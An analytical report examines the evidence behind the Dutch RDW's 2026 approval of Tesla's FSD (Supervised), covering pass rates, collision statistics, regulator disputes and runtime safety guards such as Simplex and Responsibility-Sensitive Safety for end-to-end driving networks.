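In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the European Union to approve Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which drives in cities and on motorways while a person supervises. The system's core is a neural network trained to imitate good human driving. Tesla published much of the evidence for its application and sorted part of it by road element, such as roundabouts and crosswalks. Outsiders can therefore examine what Tesla offered as proof that an end-to-end policy is safe, and some of what RDW accepted.

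### UN Regulation 171 and the exemption for new technology

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which handle steering and speed together while the driver remains responsible. It limits which manoeuvres a system may start by itself and when the driver may let go of the wheel. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, authorities can already approve hands-off systems for motorways, but similar systems otherwise require the driver's hands on the wheel.

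A manufacturer whose design breaks these limits can apply for the new-technology exemption in Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858. It must explain why the technology conflicts with the rules and show that the vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant provisional approval for its own country, and other member states may recognise that approval. RDW notes that Ford's hands-off motorway system, BlueCruise, has an approval under the same article.

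Approval for the whole EU requires a vote of the member states. The European Transport Safety Council's letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if member states agree, Article 40 obliges the European Commission to adapt the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. One company's evidence could therefore change the requirements for every carmaker.

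### Tesla's five requests

*Article 39*, Tesla's dashboard of evidence, gives three reasons for the conflict with Regulation 171. The network chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla calls incompatible with deterministic, rule-based regulation. The regulation also rules out learned actions that Tesla considers safe. Finally, Tesla says the regulation restricts the system's use so much that drivers would not adopt it.

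The first reason is weaker than the other two. A limit on speed or sideways acceleration applies to what the car does, and a tester can measure that without knowing how the car chose its path. Learning does make it hard to prove in advance that the car will always respect the limit. But most of Tesla's requests ask for permission to do things that the regulation forbids to any system, learned or hand-written:

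| Request | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres and omit hands-on reminders on motorways, if a camera can monitor the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manually driven Teslas |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
| Start manoeuvres even when the system has detected a distracted driver | A distraction warning preceded only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes |
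| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55–75% fewer events of 3 m/s² or more than in manual driving |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic | At or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of 680 samples |

Some of this evidence doesn't address the question the request raises. The third request concerns lane changes with a distracted driver. Even 2.5 per cent of 513 million is about 13 million lane changes, and the percentage doesn't measure how safe those were. The acceleration data show that the car seldom exceeds the limit, but not that it is safe when it does. The limit matters at ordinary roundabouts, because a car circling at a radius of 15 m reaches 3 m/s² at about 24 km/h. The speed samples show that the car keeps up with traffic, but they don't compare the risk of doing so with the risk of obeying the posted speed limit.

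Tesla also argues against judging the system by its manoeuvres alone, because its safety depends on driver monitoring, system limits, warnings and driver education as well. This is an argument for validating the car and its driver together, which makes it harder to tell from the results how well the network drives.

### Pass rates by road element

The most direct evidence on separate capabilities comes from fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose them for their density of difficult places and did not train the network on them. Trained safety drivers completed 611 runs between 1 June and 27 November 2025. Each encounter with a listed road element counted as one test, for a total of about 233,000. These are some of the results:

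| Road element | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 99.2% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 99.7% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 97.5% |
| Giving way at a cycle lane | 7,108 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 98.9% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 92.9% |
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 92.9% |
| Motorway exit | 861 | 51 | 94.1% |

A test counted as a pass if the car handled the situation safely and legally without the safety driver having to take over. It counted as a failure if the driver took over to keep the car safe or to prevent a traffic violation. Many failures may therefore have been minor, such as drifting into an empty bus lane. The score also depends on the safety driver, because a more patient one would have let some of those situations resolve themselves.

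The car failed 2,267 tests across all the elements. The runs cover about 22,900 km if the drivers completed each one, so the car failed a test roughly every 10 km. One takeover may have counted against several elements, such as an intersection and its traffic light, which would make takeovers rarer than that. But Tesla left out takeovers between the listed elements. Ordinary driving should need fewer takeovers than these routes, which concentrate difficulties.

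Tesla reports no "safety-critical" events in any of the tests, although its pass criteria don't define the term. That result reflects both the car and the safety driver, who stepped in whenever the situation seemed to require it, so nobody knows how many of the 2,267 failures would have ended in a collision without the driver.

The tests have one clear advantage over a track test of a single function because the car drove through real cities, where it could meet a roundabout, cyclists, rain and an impatient driver behind it at the same time. The results include whatever combinations occurred, but the published tables don't identify them, so a reader can't compare how the car handled an empty roundabout with how it handled one full of cyclists.

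The test results separate weather and time of day. In rain, the car passed 99.4 per cent of intersections and 99.3 per cent of roundabouts, slightly more than overall. Outside daytime, it failed about 0.9 per cent of intersection tests, compared with 0.7 per cent. These differences are small, and the mix of cities may explain them. The results give no sign that rain or darkness made the car much worse at intersections, at least in the weather in which Tesla chose to test.

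### One exit, driven again and again

Each run contained about 380 tests, so the six routes have roughly 2,000 test locations in total, and the car passed each one about a hundred times. The 233,000 tests are therefore correlated, like the trials Salako and Zhao studied, and provide less evidence than tests at 233,000 different junctions would.

Failures in the daytime results depend strongly on the place. Tesla lists the results in six groups, apparently one for each city. The car failed 26 of 113 motorway exits in one group and none of 507 in the other five. That group also has 113 motorway entries, so the failures probably come from a single exit that the car met once on every run. Bus lane failures are similarly concentrated, with 58 out of 291 in one group and 3 out of 556 in all the others.

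The 94.1 per cent pass rate for motorway exits is thus an average of many exits that the car almost always handled and one that it failed nearly a quarter of the time. The average is irrelevant to a commuter who uses that exit. Tesla scored motorway exits as a single capability, but the network's reliability varies from one exit to another. The failures might be caused by an unusual sign, a short slip road or an error in the map, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

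High pass rates also accumulate into frequent failures over a journey. Consider a city trip with 10 roundabouts, 20 intersections and 20 crosswalks. If all the failures were independent, the chance of a trip without any would be

0.989¹⁰ × 0.992²⁰ × 0.997²⁰ ≈ 0.72,

so more than one trip in four would include a failure. Independence is doubtful here. The individual failure rates add up to about 33 per cent, so by the union bound at least 67 per cent of trips with these average rates would be free of failures. If the failures always occurred together, the share could be as high as 99 per cent. To narrow this range, Tesla would have to publish how many complete runs had no takeover, which it could count from the same records.

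### The version on the road

Tesla presents results from six months of fixed-route runs without separating them by software version. If it updated the network during that time, the pass rates are averages over several networks. A junction that one version handled badly and the next handled well would look the same as one that both handled moderately well. If the last version performed worse, passes by earlier versions could keep the average high enough to hide it.

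The car that RDW approved ran version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026), so the results come from software at least two months older. Tesla may have repeated the routes with the approved version. The published pass rates can't show that the approved version drives as well, because researchers have measured regressions after retraining.

### The driver in the collision figures

Tesla's largest body of evidence is its North American customer fleet, which drove nearly two billion miles with the system in 2025. The dashboard compares its collision rates with those of manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking and other active safety features. It keeps four types of road separate. The table gives major collisions, the more severe of Tesla's two categories, per million miles:

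| Road | System on, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main through road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Busy urban street | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

The rate with the system on is 40 to 69 per cent lower than for North American drivers. Compared with European drivers, who crash less, the advantage disappears on motorways and shrinks to 4 per cent on local streets, a difference that could be due to chance. It remains statistically significant on main through roads (43 per cent) and busy urban streets (16 per cent). None of these figures measures how the system performs on European roads.

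The comparison may also reflect when people choose to use the system. Tesla says it could not control for traffic density, weather, lighting or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations rather than causal estimates. Suppose collisions are four times as common in difficult conditions, and that these conditions make up 30 per cent of manual driving but only 10 per cent of driving with the system on. The system's collision rate would be 32 per cent lower even if it drove only as well as people do. This difference would explain part of Tesla's result but not the largest reductions.

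Even a perfectly controlled comparison would measure a person and a network working together. Let r be how often the network makes an error that would cause a collision if nobody acted, and c the share of those errors that the driver corrects. Collisions then occur at a rate of

r × (1 − c).

If the network made such an error every 1,000 km and drivers corrected 999 out of 1,000, there would be one collision per million kilometres. If drivers corrected only 99 out of 100, there would be ten. A low collision rate can therefore come from good driving by the network or from attentive drivers, and collision figures alone can't distinguish the two. This matters most if Tesla or anyone else uses the supervised record as evidence that the system is safe without supervision.

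Fleet data can show whether updates helped on average. From 2024 to 2025, the rate of minor collisions fell by about 40 per cent on the three types of non-motorway road, while the change on motorways was too small to distinguish from chance. But the data are too coarse to rule out a regression. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the rate on busy urban streets rose by a quarter, from 0.91 to 1.14 per million miles. The two quarters had 102 and 176 collisions, each over more than 100 million miles, so the rise could be due to chance or the season. If one capability had got worse and caused a small share of those collisions, the quarterly totals would not have shown it.

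In Europe, Tesla's engineers drove the system for about a million miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to it. By the rule of three, this puts an upper limit of about three per million miles on the rate of such collisions, which is well above the rates for major collisions in ordinary European driving. In the same programme, Tesla's staff drove almost two million miles manually, also without a collision.

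### What RDW tested

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June 2026, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. Testing took over 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, and included busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with the system in Europe, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

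These tests are more independent than anything Tesla could supply, but RDW has not published results for individual manoeuvres, saying that commercially sensitive information limits what it can release. The number of runs alone supports only modest claims. If RDW had divided 1,000 runs evenly among the 24 road elements in Tesla's table and seen no failures, each element would have about 42 passes, enough to put an upper bound of about 7 per cent on its failure rate. A long run through a city would supply more evidence because it would cover many elements at once. RDW's engineers could also choose the situations that worried them most, and those tests would be more informative than the same number of routine encounters.

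To assess safety, RDW compared European test vehicles with the system to recent Teslas without it, which avoids comparing new cars with old ones. But 1.8 million km is too short a distance to compare collision rates. At the European manual rates in Tesla's data, about 0.3 major collisions would be expected over that distance, so a car no safer than the others would probably have none. A comparison at this scale has to use more frequent events, such as emergency braking. Tesla reports 77 to 97 per cent fewer emergency braking activations in Europe with the system on, but its own engineering drivers supervised the system, while customers drove the comparison cars.

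After the approval, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW's explanation doesn't define "relevant", and the strength of the evidence depends on what it means. Tesla's figures for manual driving in Europe imply about four major collisions over that distance, or slightly fewer if owners used the system mainly on motorways. If RDW counted every such collision and found none, the supervised system probably did better than manual driving. If it counted only collisions that the system caused, the two records aren't comparable, because the manual figures include crashes that were other people's fault.

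By late November, RDW had changed its emphasis, saying that it had not had to intervene over relevant incidents since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). An authority can decide not to intervene for many reasons, so this is a weaker claim than a count of zero incidents. Monthly totals of kilometres, collisions and takeovers by software version would be more informative than either statement.

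### The objections and RDW's replies

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW nine questions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for the evidence that the system improves safety beyond the emergency braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires. It cites a 2024 review by the American insurers' research institute, which found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It also asks how well the monitoring works when a driver holds a phone, whether RDW tested at night, and how RDW established that the system would be equally safe in countries with different roads.

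Driver attention is as important as the system's driving. Hands-off operation could make people slower to take over, and a system that seldom errs may encourage them to stop watching. Tesla responds with data from its driver monitoring, such as 67 per cent fewer fatigue events on motorways than in manual driving. Those data come from North America and include only what the monitoring detected, whereas ETSC asked how often it misses something.

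ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also uses recordings of individual errors on Dutch roads as evidence, including one of a car crossing a solid white line. A recording proves that an error can happen, but it can't establish how often without a count of correctly driven kilometres. It is most useful as a test case, since engineers can return to the place and check whether the next version repeats the error.

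In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW its self-published safety statistics during the approval process. Independent researchers said the figures amounted to misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). RDW said that Tesla had not supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). In a longer explanation, it stressed that it had verified the data and run its own tests.

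RDW's European comparison avoids several weaknesses of Tesla's public statistics, so criticism of those statistics doesn't refute the approval. But RDW has asked the public to trust an analysis it has not released. Another reason for caution comes from emails obtained by Reuters. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a bill of €365,000. This doesn't show that RDW gave in, and RDW could settle the matter most simply by publishing the test results.

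RDW has said that European cars run different software from American ones and that the American version is "NOT comparable" to the European one. If so, ETSC can't assume that errors seen in America will occur in Europe, and Tesla can't assume that its two billion American miles are evidence of how the car it wants to sell to Europeans will perform. The two versions may be similar enough for American evidence to apply in Europe, but somebody would have to show this for each capability.

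### The lower speed margin and the European vote

The approved system let drivers set a speed up to 50 per cent above the limit. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC asked governments to reject this function and a second speed-related one. Several governments shared its concern. On 3 November 2026, RDW approved changes that cut the margin to 10 per cent, which lowered the highest setting on an 80 km/h road from 120 to 88 km/h. Tesla had requested the changes, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

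凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, other speed functions are off by default, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW concluded that the changes would not harm the car's driving or have unexpected effects. It left the approval document unchanged and informed the nine other countries that had recognised it. Neither the article nor RDW's short notice that it had "assessed and approved" the changes names a driving test that anyone repeated.

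For this particular change, a light review is defensible. If Tesla only lowered a setting and kept the weights, the car now drives within a narrower range of speeds that the approval already covered, so earlier tests at those speeds still apply. Slower cars also meet slightly different traffic, such as more vehicles overtaking them, but earlier tests should have included this ordinary situation. If the same download contained a retrained network, the earlier tests would no longer apply, and someone outside RDW can't tell which happened.

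San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, reports that RDW validated further limits on 16 November, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. These limits constrain the system from outside and are much easier to assess one at a time than a change to how it drives. The case therefore doesn't show what RDW would require after Tesla retrains the network to fix, say, its handling of bus lanes.

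As of 4 December 2026, the member states were due to vote on 15 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, long a critic, said it would vote in favour and asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Germany and Italy had also signalled support. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission was still asking for further safety changes. A rejection would invalidate the approvals in force in the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries.

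### Investigations and recalls aimed at single behaviours

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and regulators do not approve such systems before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards, and each case tends to concern one behaviour. ETSC's letter mentions two open investigations into Tesla's system, one into violations such as running red lights and one into failures to detect or warn of degraded cameras, for example in glare.

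The red-light case looks like a fault in a single capability, but location mattered here too. According to NHTSA's opening summary from October 2025, several Teslas failed at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla later took action there. Tesla might have corrected the map at that junction or changed the network for every junction. The public summary doesn't include enough detail to tell which, and only a change to the network would call for new tests elsewhere.

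The camera case involves a chain of failures. Glare hides part of the road, the system does not detect the loss of visibility, and the driver is warned too late or not at all. A system could pass separate tests of driving in clear weather and of issuing driver warnings on command and still fail this way. The driver is also part of the chain. According to ETSC, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. Those findings concern how drivers supervise the system, which a better network score at roundabouts would not address.

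Tesla's earlier recalls also named specific behaviours. In February 2022, Tesla disabled a function that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. A year later, it recalled about 363,000 vehicles over four behaviours: entering intersections on a late yellow light, stopping too briefly at stop signs, responding poorly to changes in the speed limit, and driving straight from turn-only lanes. Both recalls predate the end-to-end network of 2024. Tesla's reports to NHTSA describe the planned corrections but give no before-and-after results for other behaviours, so they can't show whether the corrections caused regressions.

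The clearest public example of an update that disturbed another function is a release that Tesla withdrew in October 2021. Elon Musk said before the release that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights. Tesla distributed the update anyway after a short delay, then returned cars to the previous version within about a day, after drivers reported false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. Tesla's recall report, which covered 11,704 vehicles, traced the problem to a break in communication between two chips. The neural networks on one chip then ran irregularly and miscalculated other vehicles' speeds, which triggered the brakes.

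An update to one part of the driving software had made emergency braking unreliable, even though braking had its own tests and regulation and the stack was modular, with several networks and much hand-written code. The interference came through timing and faulty data, two of the routes that ISO 26262 tells engineers to block. Because the components were separate, Tesla could trace the false braking to a particular chip and a particular signal, which would be harder in an end-to-end network. For the same reason, the case isn't evidence about forgetting in shared weights.

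### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo's robotaxis have no supervising driver, so their errors are better evidence about the system itself. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its city service running, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

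The failure seems to arise when the car has to combine capabilities. A car can pass separate tests of following a freeway lane, steering around cones and yielding to a police car, and still misjudge a closure where police are blocking the lane it would normally follow. The failure could also come from a gap in one capability, recognising closed roads, that happened to appear on freeways first. In that case, Waymo would have a reason to test closures in cities as well.

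Waymo paused freeway rides, which narrowed the operational design domain without changing the driving software. The pause can't cause a regression in the city because the cars there drive exactly as they did before, although they may now make longer trips on city streets. Ending the pause is harder, because if Waymo retrains its networks to respect freeway closures and the same networks drive in the city, it will have to test the city service again too.

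## Guards and separated designs that can be checked on their own

Because retesting every capability after each update is expensive, many engineers put a guard between the network and the car's controls. A guard is a simpler component that checks each action the network proposes while driving and can substitute a different one. If the guard prevents a certain kind of accident no matter what the network proposes, a team can validate the guard for that kind of accident and then retrain the network without repeating the validation.

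### The Simplex architecture

Most guards follow a three-part design called Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a primary controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, that does the normal work but has not been fully verified. A simpler safety controller can take over, and decision logic chooses between the two. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the safety controller performs a single predefined roll and pull-up.

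The decision logic has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 33.3 m to stop, so it can still recover at 35 m. But if the logic runs ten times a second and the network may accelerate the car at 3 m/s², the car could be 2 m closer and travelling at 20.3 m/s by the next check, when it would need 34.3 m to stop. The logic therefore has to switch if the car is closer than about 36.4 m.

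The safety proof depends on the braking, the switching rule and the car's motion, but not on the network's weights. It therefore holds for any network in the guarded car, including a retrained one.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional scheme, the safety controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. That would be impractical for a car that meets a doubtful situation every few kilometres. Their version returns control to the network and retrains it after an unsafe proposal. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows switching back once the system is safe and stable.

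Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that even the safety controller does not have to be verified in advance if the system checks its commands while running. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions within each group, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

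### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A guard for driving needs a definition of "too close". Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. No model can prevent every accident, since a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't stop other cars from hitting it. RSS formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

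For the first rule, they consider the worst reasonable case. The car ahead brakes as hard as b_max. The car behind accelerates at up to a_acc during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. If the two cars start at speeds v_f (front) and v_r (rear), the rear car needs a distance of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead. Then

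d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 m,

which is a gap of 2.6 seconds. The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can always brake at 6 m/s², 39 m is enough. If worn tyres limit it to 3 m/s², it needs 119 m, and a guard that enforces 79 m no longer prevents the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because cautious ones make the guarantee more reliable but obstruct traffic. With no limit on b_max, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and keep 135 m away.

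They also chose the RSS definitions so that requirements about different vehicles don't conflict. Each nearby vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and keeping to the lowest limit satisfies them all. If the rules also required the car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS avoids the kind of conflict that arises with the cyclist in the 3.5 m lane, but it does so by not requiring the car to make progress.

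*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified parts of RSS, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars travelling towards each other. The proofs take the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given, so they don't show whether the car measures them correctly.

### What NVIDIA, Waymo and Wayve describe

NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, runs two complete driving systems in parallel, a modular stack and an end-to-end model. In a product diagram from NVIDIA (2025), guardrails send either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" to the controls. In January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026). By September, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun was describing an arbitration layer that evaluates paths from both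 stacks in real time and selects one, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

These two accounts imply different safety arguments. A switch triggered by low confidence misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. Comparing the two paths could catch those errors too. But if one stack detects a stopped lorry and the other doesn't, the arbitration layer has to choose between them, so there must be separate evidence that it chooses correctly.

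NVIDIA describes its classical guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including emergency braking and lane departure warning. Established tests of single functions apply to these much as they do in a conventional car, so testing them separately is still useful.

NVIDIA still calls for evidence about the complete system alongside the guardrails. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues set a target for each requirement, an approach that validates the system by capability with the learned planner included. In their examples, emergency braking may activate without cause at high speed at most once per 10,000 hours, and unprotected turns at junctions may produce at most one serious, generally uncontrollable conflict per 20,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that the second target is met takes 60,000 hours without such a conflict. They would simulate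 only the parts of the recordings from those hours that contain relevant junctions.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate validation layer in the car that verifies the paths the company's generative model produces. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the layer independent and says it checks every path against physical limits and traffic law. But the same post calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. If parts of the layer are learned, Waymo can't show that they are correct from a short list of rules, and has to test them too.

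It is also unclear how independent the layer is. In the 2025 account, one decoder generates both the car's paths and the signals for validating them, and Waymo lists the model's object and road outputs as an aid to safety checks. An error in the shared encoders could therefore affect both the path and the check. In November 2026, cars entered a closed stretch of freeway, which shows that this architecture doesn't catch every unlawful or unwise path. The incident doesn't show whether the layer missed the closure or had no rule for it.

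Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that rivals' reliance on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models still hallucinate (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)). Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but it isn't alone in combining learned driving with other checks. At the September conference, a PwC consultant described hybrids of rules and end-to-end AI as the mainstream of development. Wayve's safety framework for AV2.0, by contrast, focuses on how the company specifies, tests and updates its single network.

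### Independent subsystems and redundancy inside a network

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed that at least two independent sensing subsystems should be able to detect any object, and that engineers should validate each subsystem by itself. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a rate far too low to demonstrate on the road. The failure probabilities of two independent subsystems multiply, so each may fail about once in 32,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 95,000 hours of recordings, close to the figure they proposed, which was on the order of 100,000 hours.

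As with ASIL decomposition, the shorter validation is enough only if the subsystems fail independently. If one failure in a hundred also disables the other subsystem, both fail together about once in three million hours, roughly 300 times more often than the target allows. Detecting such shared failures would require the long recordings that the shorter validation was meant to avoid.

In January 2026, Kirchner and colleagues proposed putting the redundancy inside one transformer (see the section on standards). They compare the network's attention mechanism, which combines the sensor encoders' outputs, to a hardware voter that chooses between redundant channels. But engineers can check a voter's decision for every combination of inputs, whereas training determines how much weight attention gives a failing camera. One of their example inputs is a depth map estimated from a single camera image.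 If dirt covers the lens, the image and the depth map are both wrong, so counting them as two channels would overstate the redundancy.

### Readable outputs and the final action

Engineers can also inspect a network's readable outputs, such as objects and lane lines. If the planner computes the path from these outputs alone, correct outputs and a verified planner together give a correct path. Most current systems also use the network's other internal features to compute the path. Waymo's model, for example, passes on objects together with "rich embeddings", which people can't read. In such systems, correct readable outputs aren't enough to guarantee a correct path, as with UniAD in CARLA.

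Some newer models also produce explanations. Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model that NVIDIA released in August 2026, can output a path, a written account of the reasoning behind it, and a label for the intended action, such as yielding. Software can compare the label with the path and flag a mismatch, such as a "yield" label on a path that doesn't yield. If the model overlooks a cyclist, however, the label, explanation and path may agree with one another and still be wrong. The version that runs in a car has about 2 billion parameters instead of 34 billion, so a team would have to repeat any such check on it.

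A guard makes better use of readable outputs because it checks the proposed action directly against the scene, regardless of how the network chose that action. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) built such a guard for TFv6, one of the CARLA policies from the long-route tests. They note that exposing the scene doesn't ensure that the policy's actions respect it.

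Their guard reads the policy's detected objects, its map, its planned path and the radar returns. It turns these into limits on the controls using five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering that is too sharp for the speed. For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop, √(2ad), where a is the braking rate and d the distance. With 20 m to stop and braking at 4 m/s², this is about 46 km/h. The guard then executes the permitted command closest to the policy's own. If the policy proposes 60 per cent throttle and a rule requires at least 30 per cent braking, the car brakes at 30 per cent and the steering stays as proposed.

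### Driving with and without a guard

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, one with familiar objects and layouts and the other with unfamiliar ones. The policy's weights stayed the same.

| | Familiar: no guard | Familiar: guard | Unfamiliar: no guard | Unfamiliar: guard |
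|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard helped most with the kinds of collision the network had most often. Collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent of routes, and collisions with pedestrians from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent. Collisions with vehicles fell only from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent, which could be due to chance in a few hundred runs. With the guard, the share of routes penalised for driving too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The unguarded scores come from a public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the researchers' own runs, so small differences may not be due to the guard.

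Unnecessary braking was a bigger problem on Bench2Drive, whose scenarios were familiar to the policy. The guard lowered the success rate there from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent, making failures about five times as common. A carmaker that added this guard to a competent policy could make ordinary driving worse while improving it in rare scenes. Which effect matters more depends on how often those scenes occur and how harmful the failures are, since a timeout usually does less harm than a collision.

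A guard's guarantee also ends where its assumptions do. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, measured this with a simulated racing car on tracks with sharper corners than its network had met in training. Their filter limits how fast the car may use up its clearance h from the track boundary:

h(next step) − h(now) ≥ −γ·h(now).

With γ = 0.08, a car with 1 m of clearance may lose at most 8 cm in one step. With γ = 0.55, it may lose 55 cm. A third version varied γ with the network's apparent confidence. The researchers ran 60 laps per version at the friction the filter assumed (1.05), and 60 more at a lower friction (0.6) without informing it:

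| Filter | Crashes, assumed friction | Lap time (s) | Crashes, low friction | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | – |
| Cautious (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Adjusted to confidence | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

At the assumed friction, every filter prevented all crashes, as the proof predicts, but filtered laps took over a quarter longer than the 15 laps the unfiltered car completed. At low friction the proof no longer applied, and the permissive filter failed in 10 laps and ran out of time in two more. The adjusted filter did well partly through luck, because the sharp corners where low friction was most dangerous also looked unfamiliar, which lowered its confidence measure. That measure can't detect friction, so the filter might not have become more cautious at a slippery corner that looked familiar.

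*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested a filter on cars crossing a simulated junction without traffic lights, with 100 cases each for three, four and five vehicles. The filter reduced the number of cases with a collision from 4, 12 and 15 to zero, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it. With only 100 cases for each number of vehicles, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

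*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that a filter for robot arms working near moving hazards cut collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of attempts. Collision-free successes rose from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent of attempts, while overall task success hardly changed (62.9 and 61.4 per cent). The robot still collided in more than a quarter of attempts with the filter, so its developers would need to know how often the underlying model creates danger.

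### Where a guard fails or gets in the way

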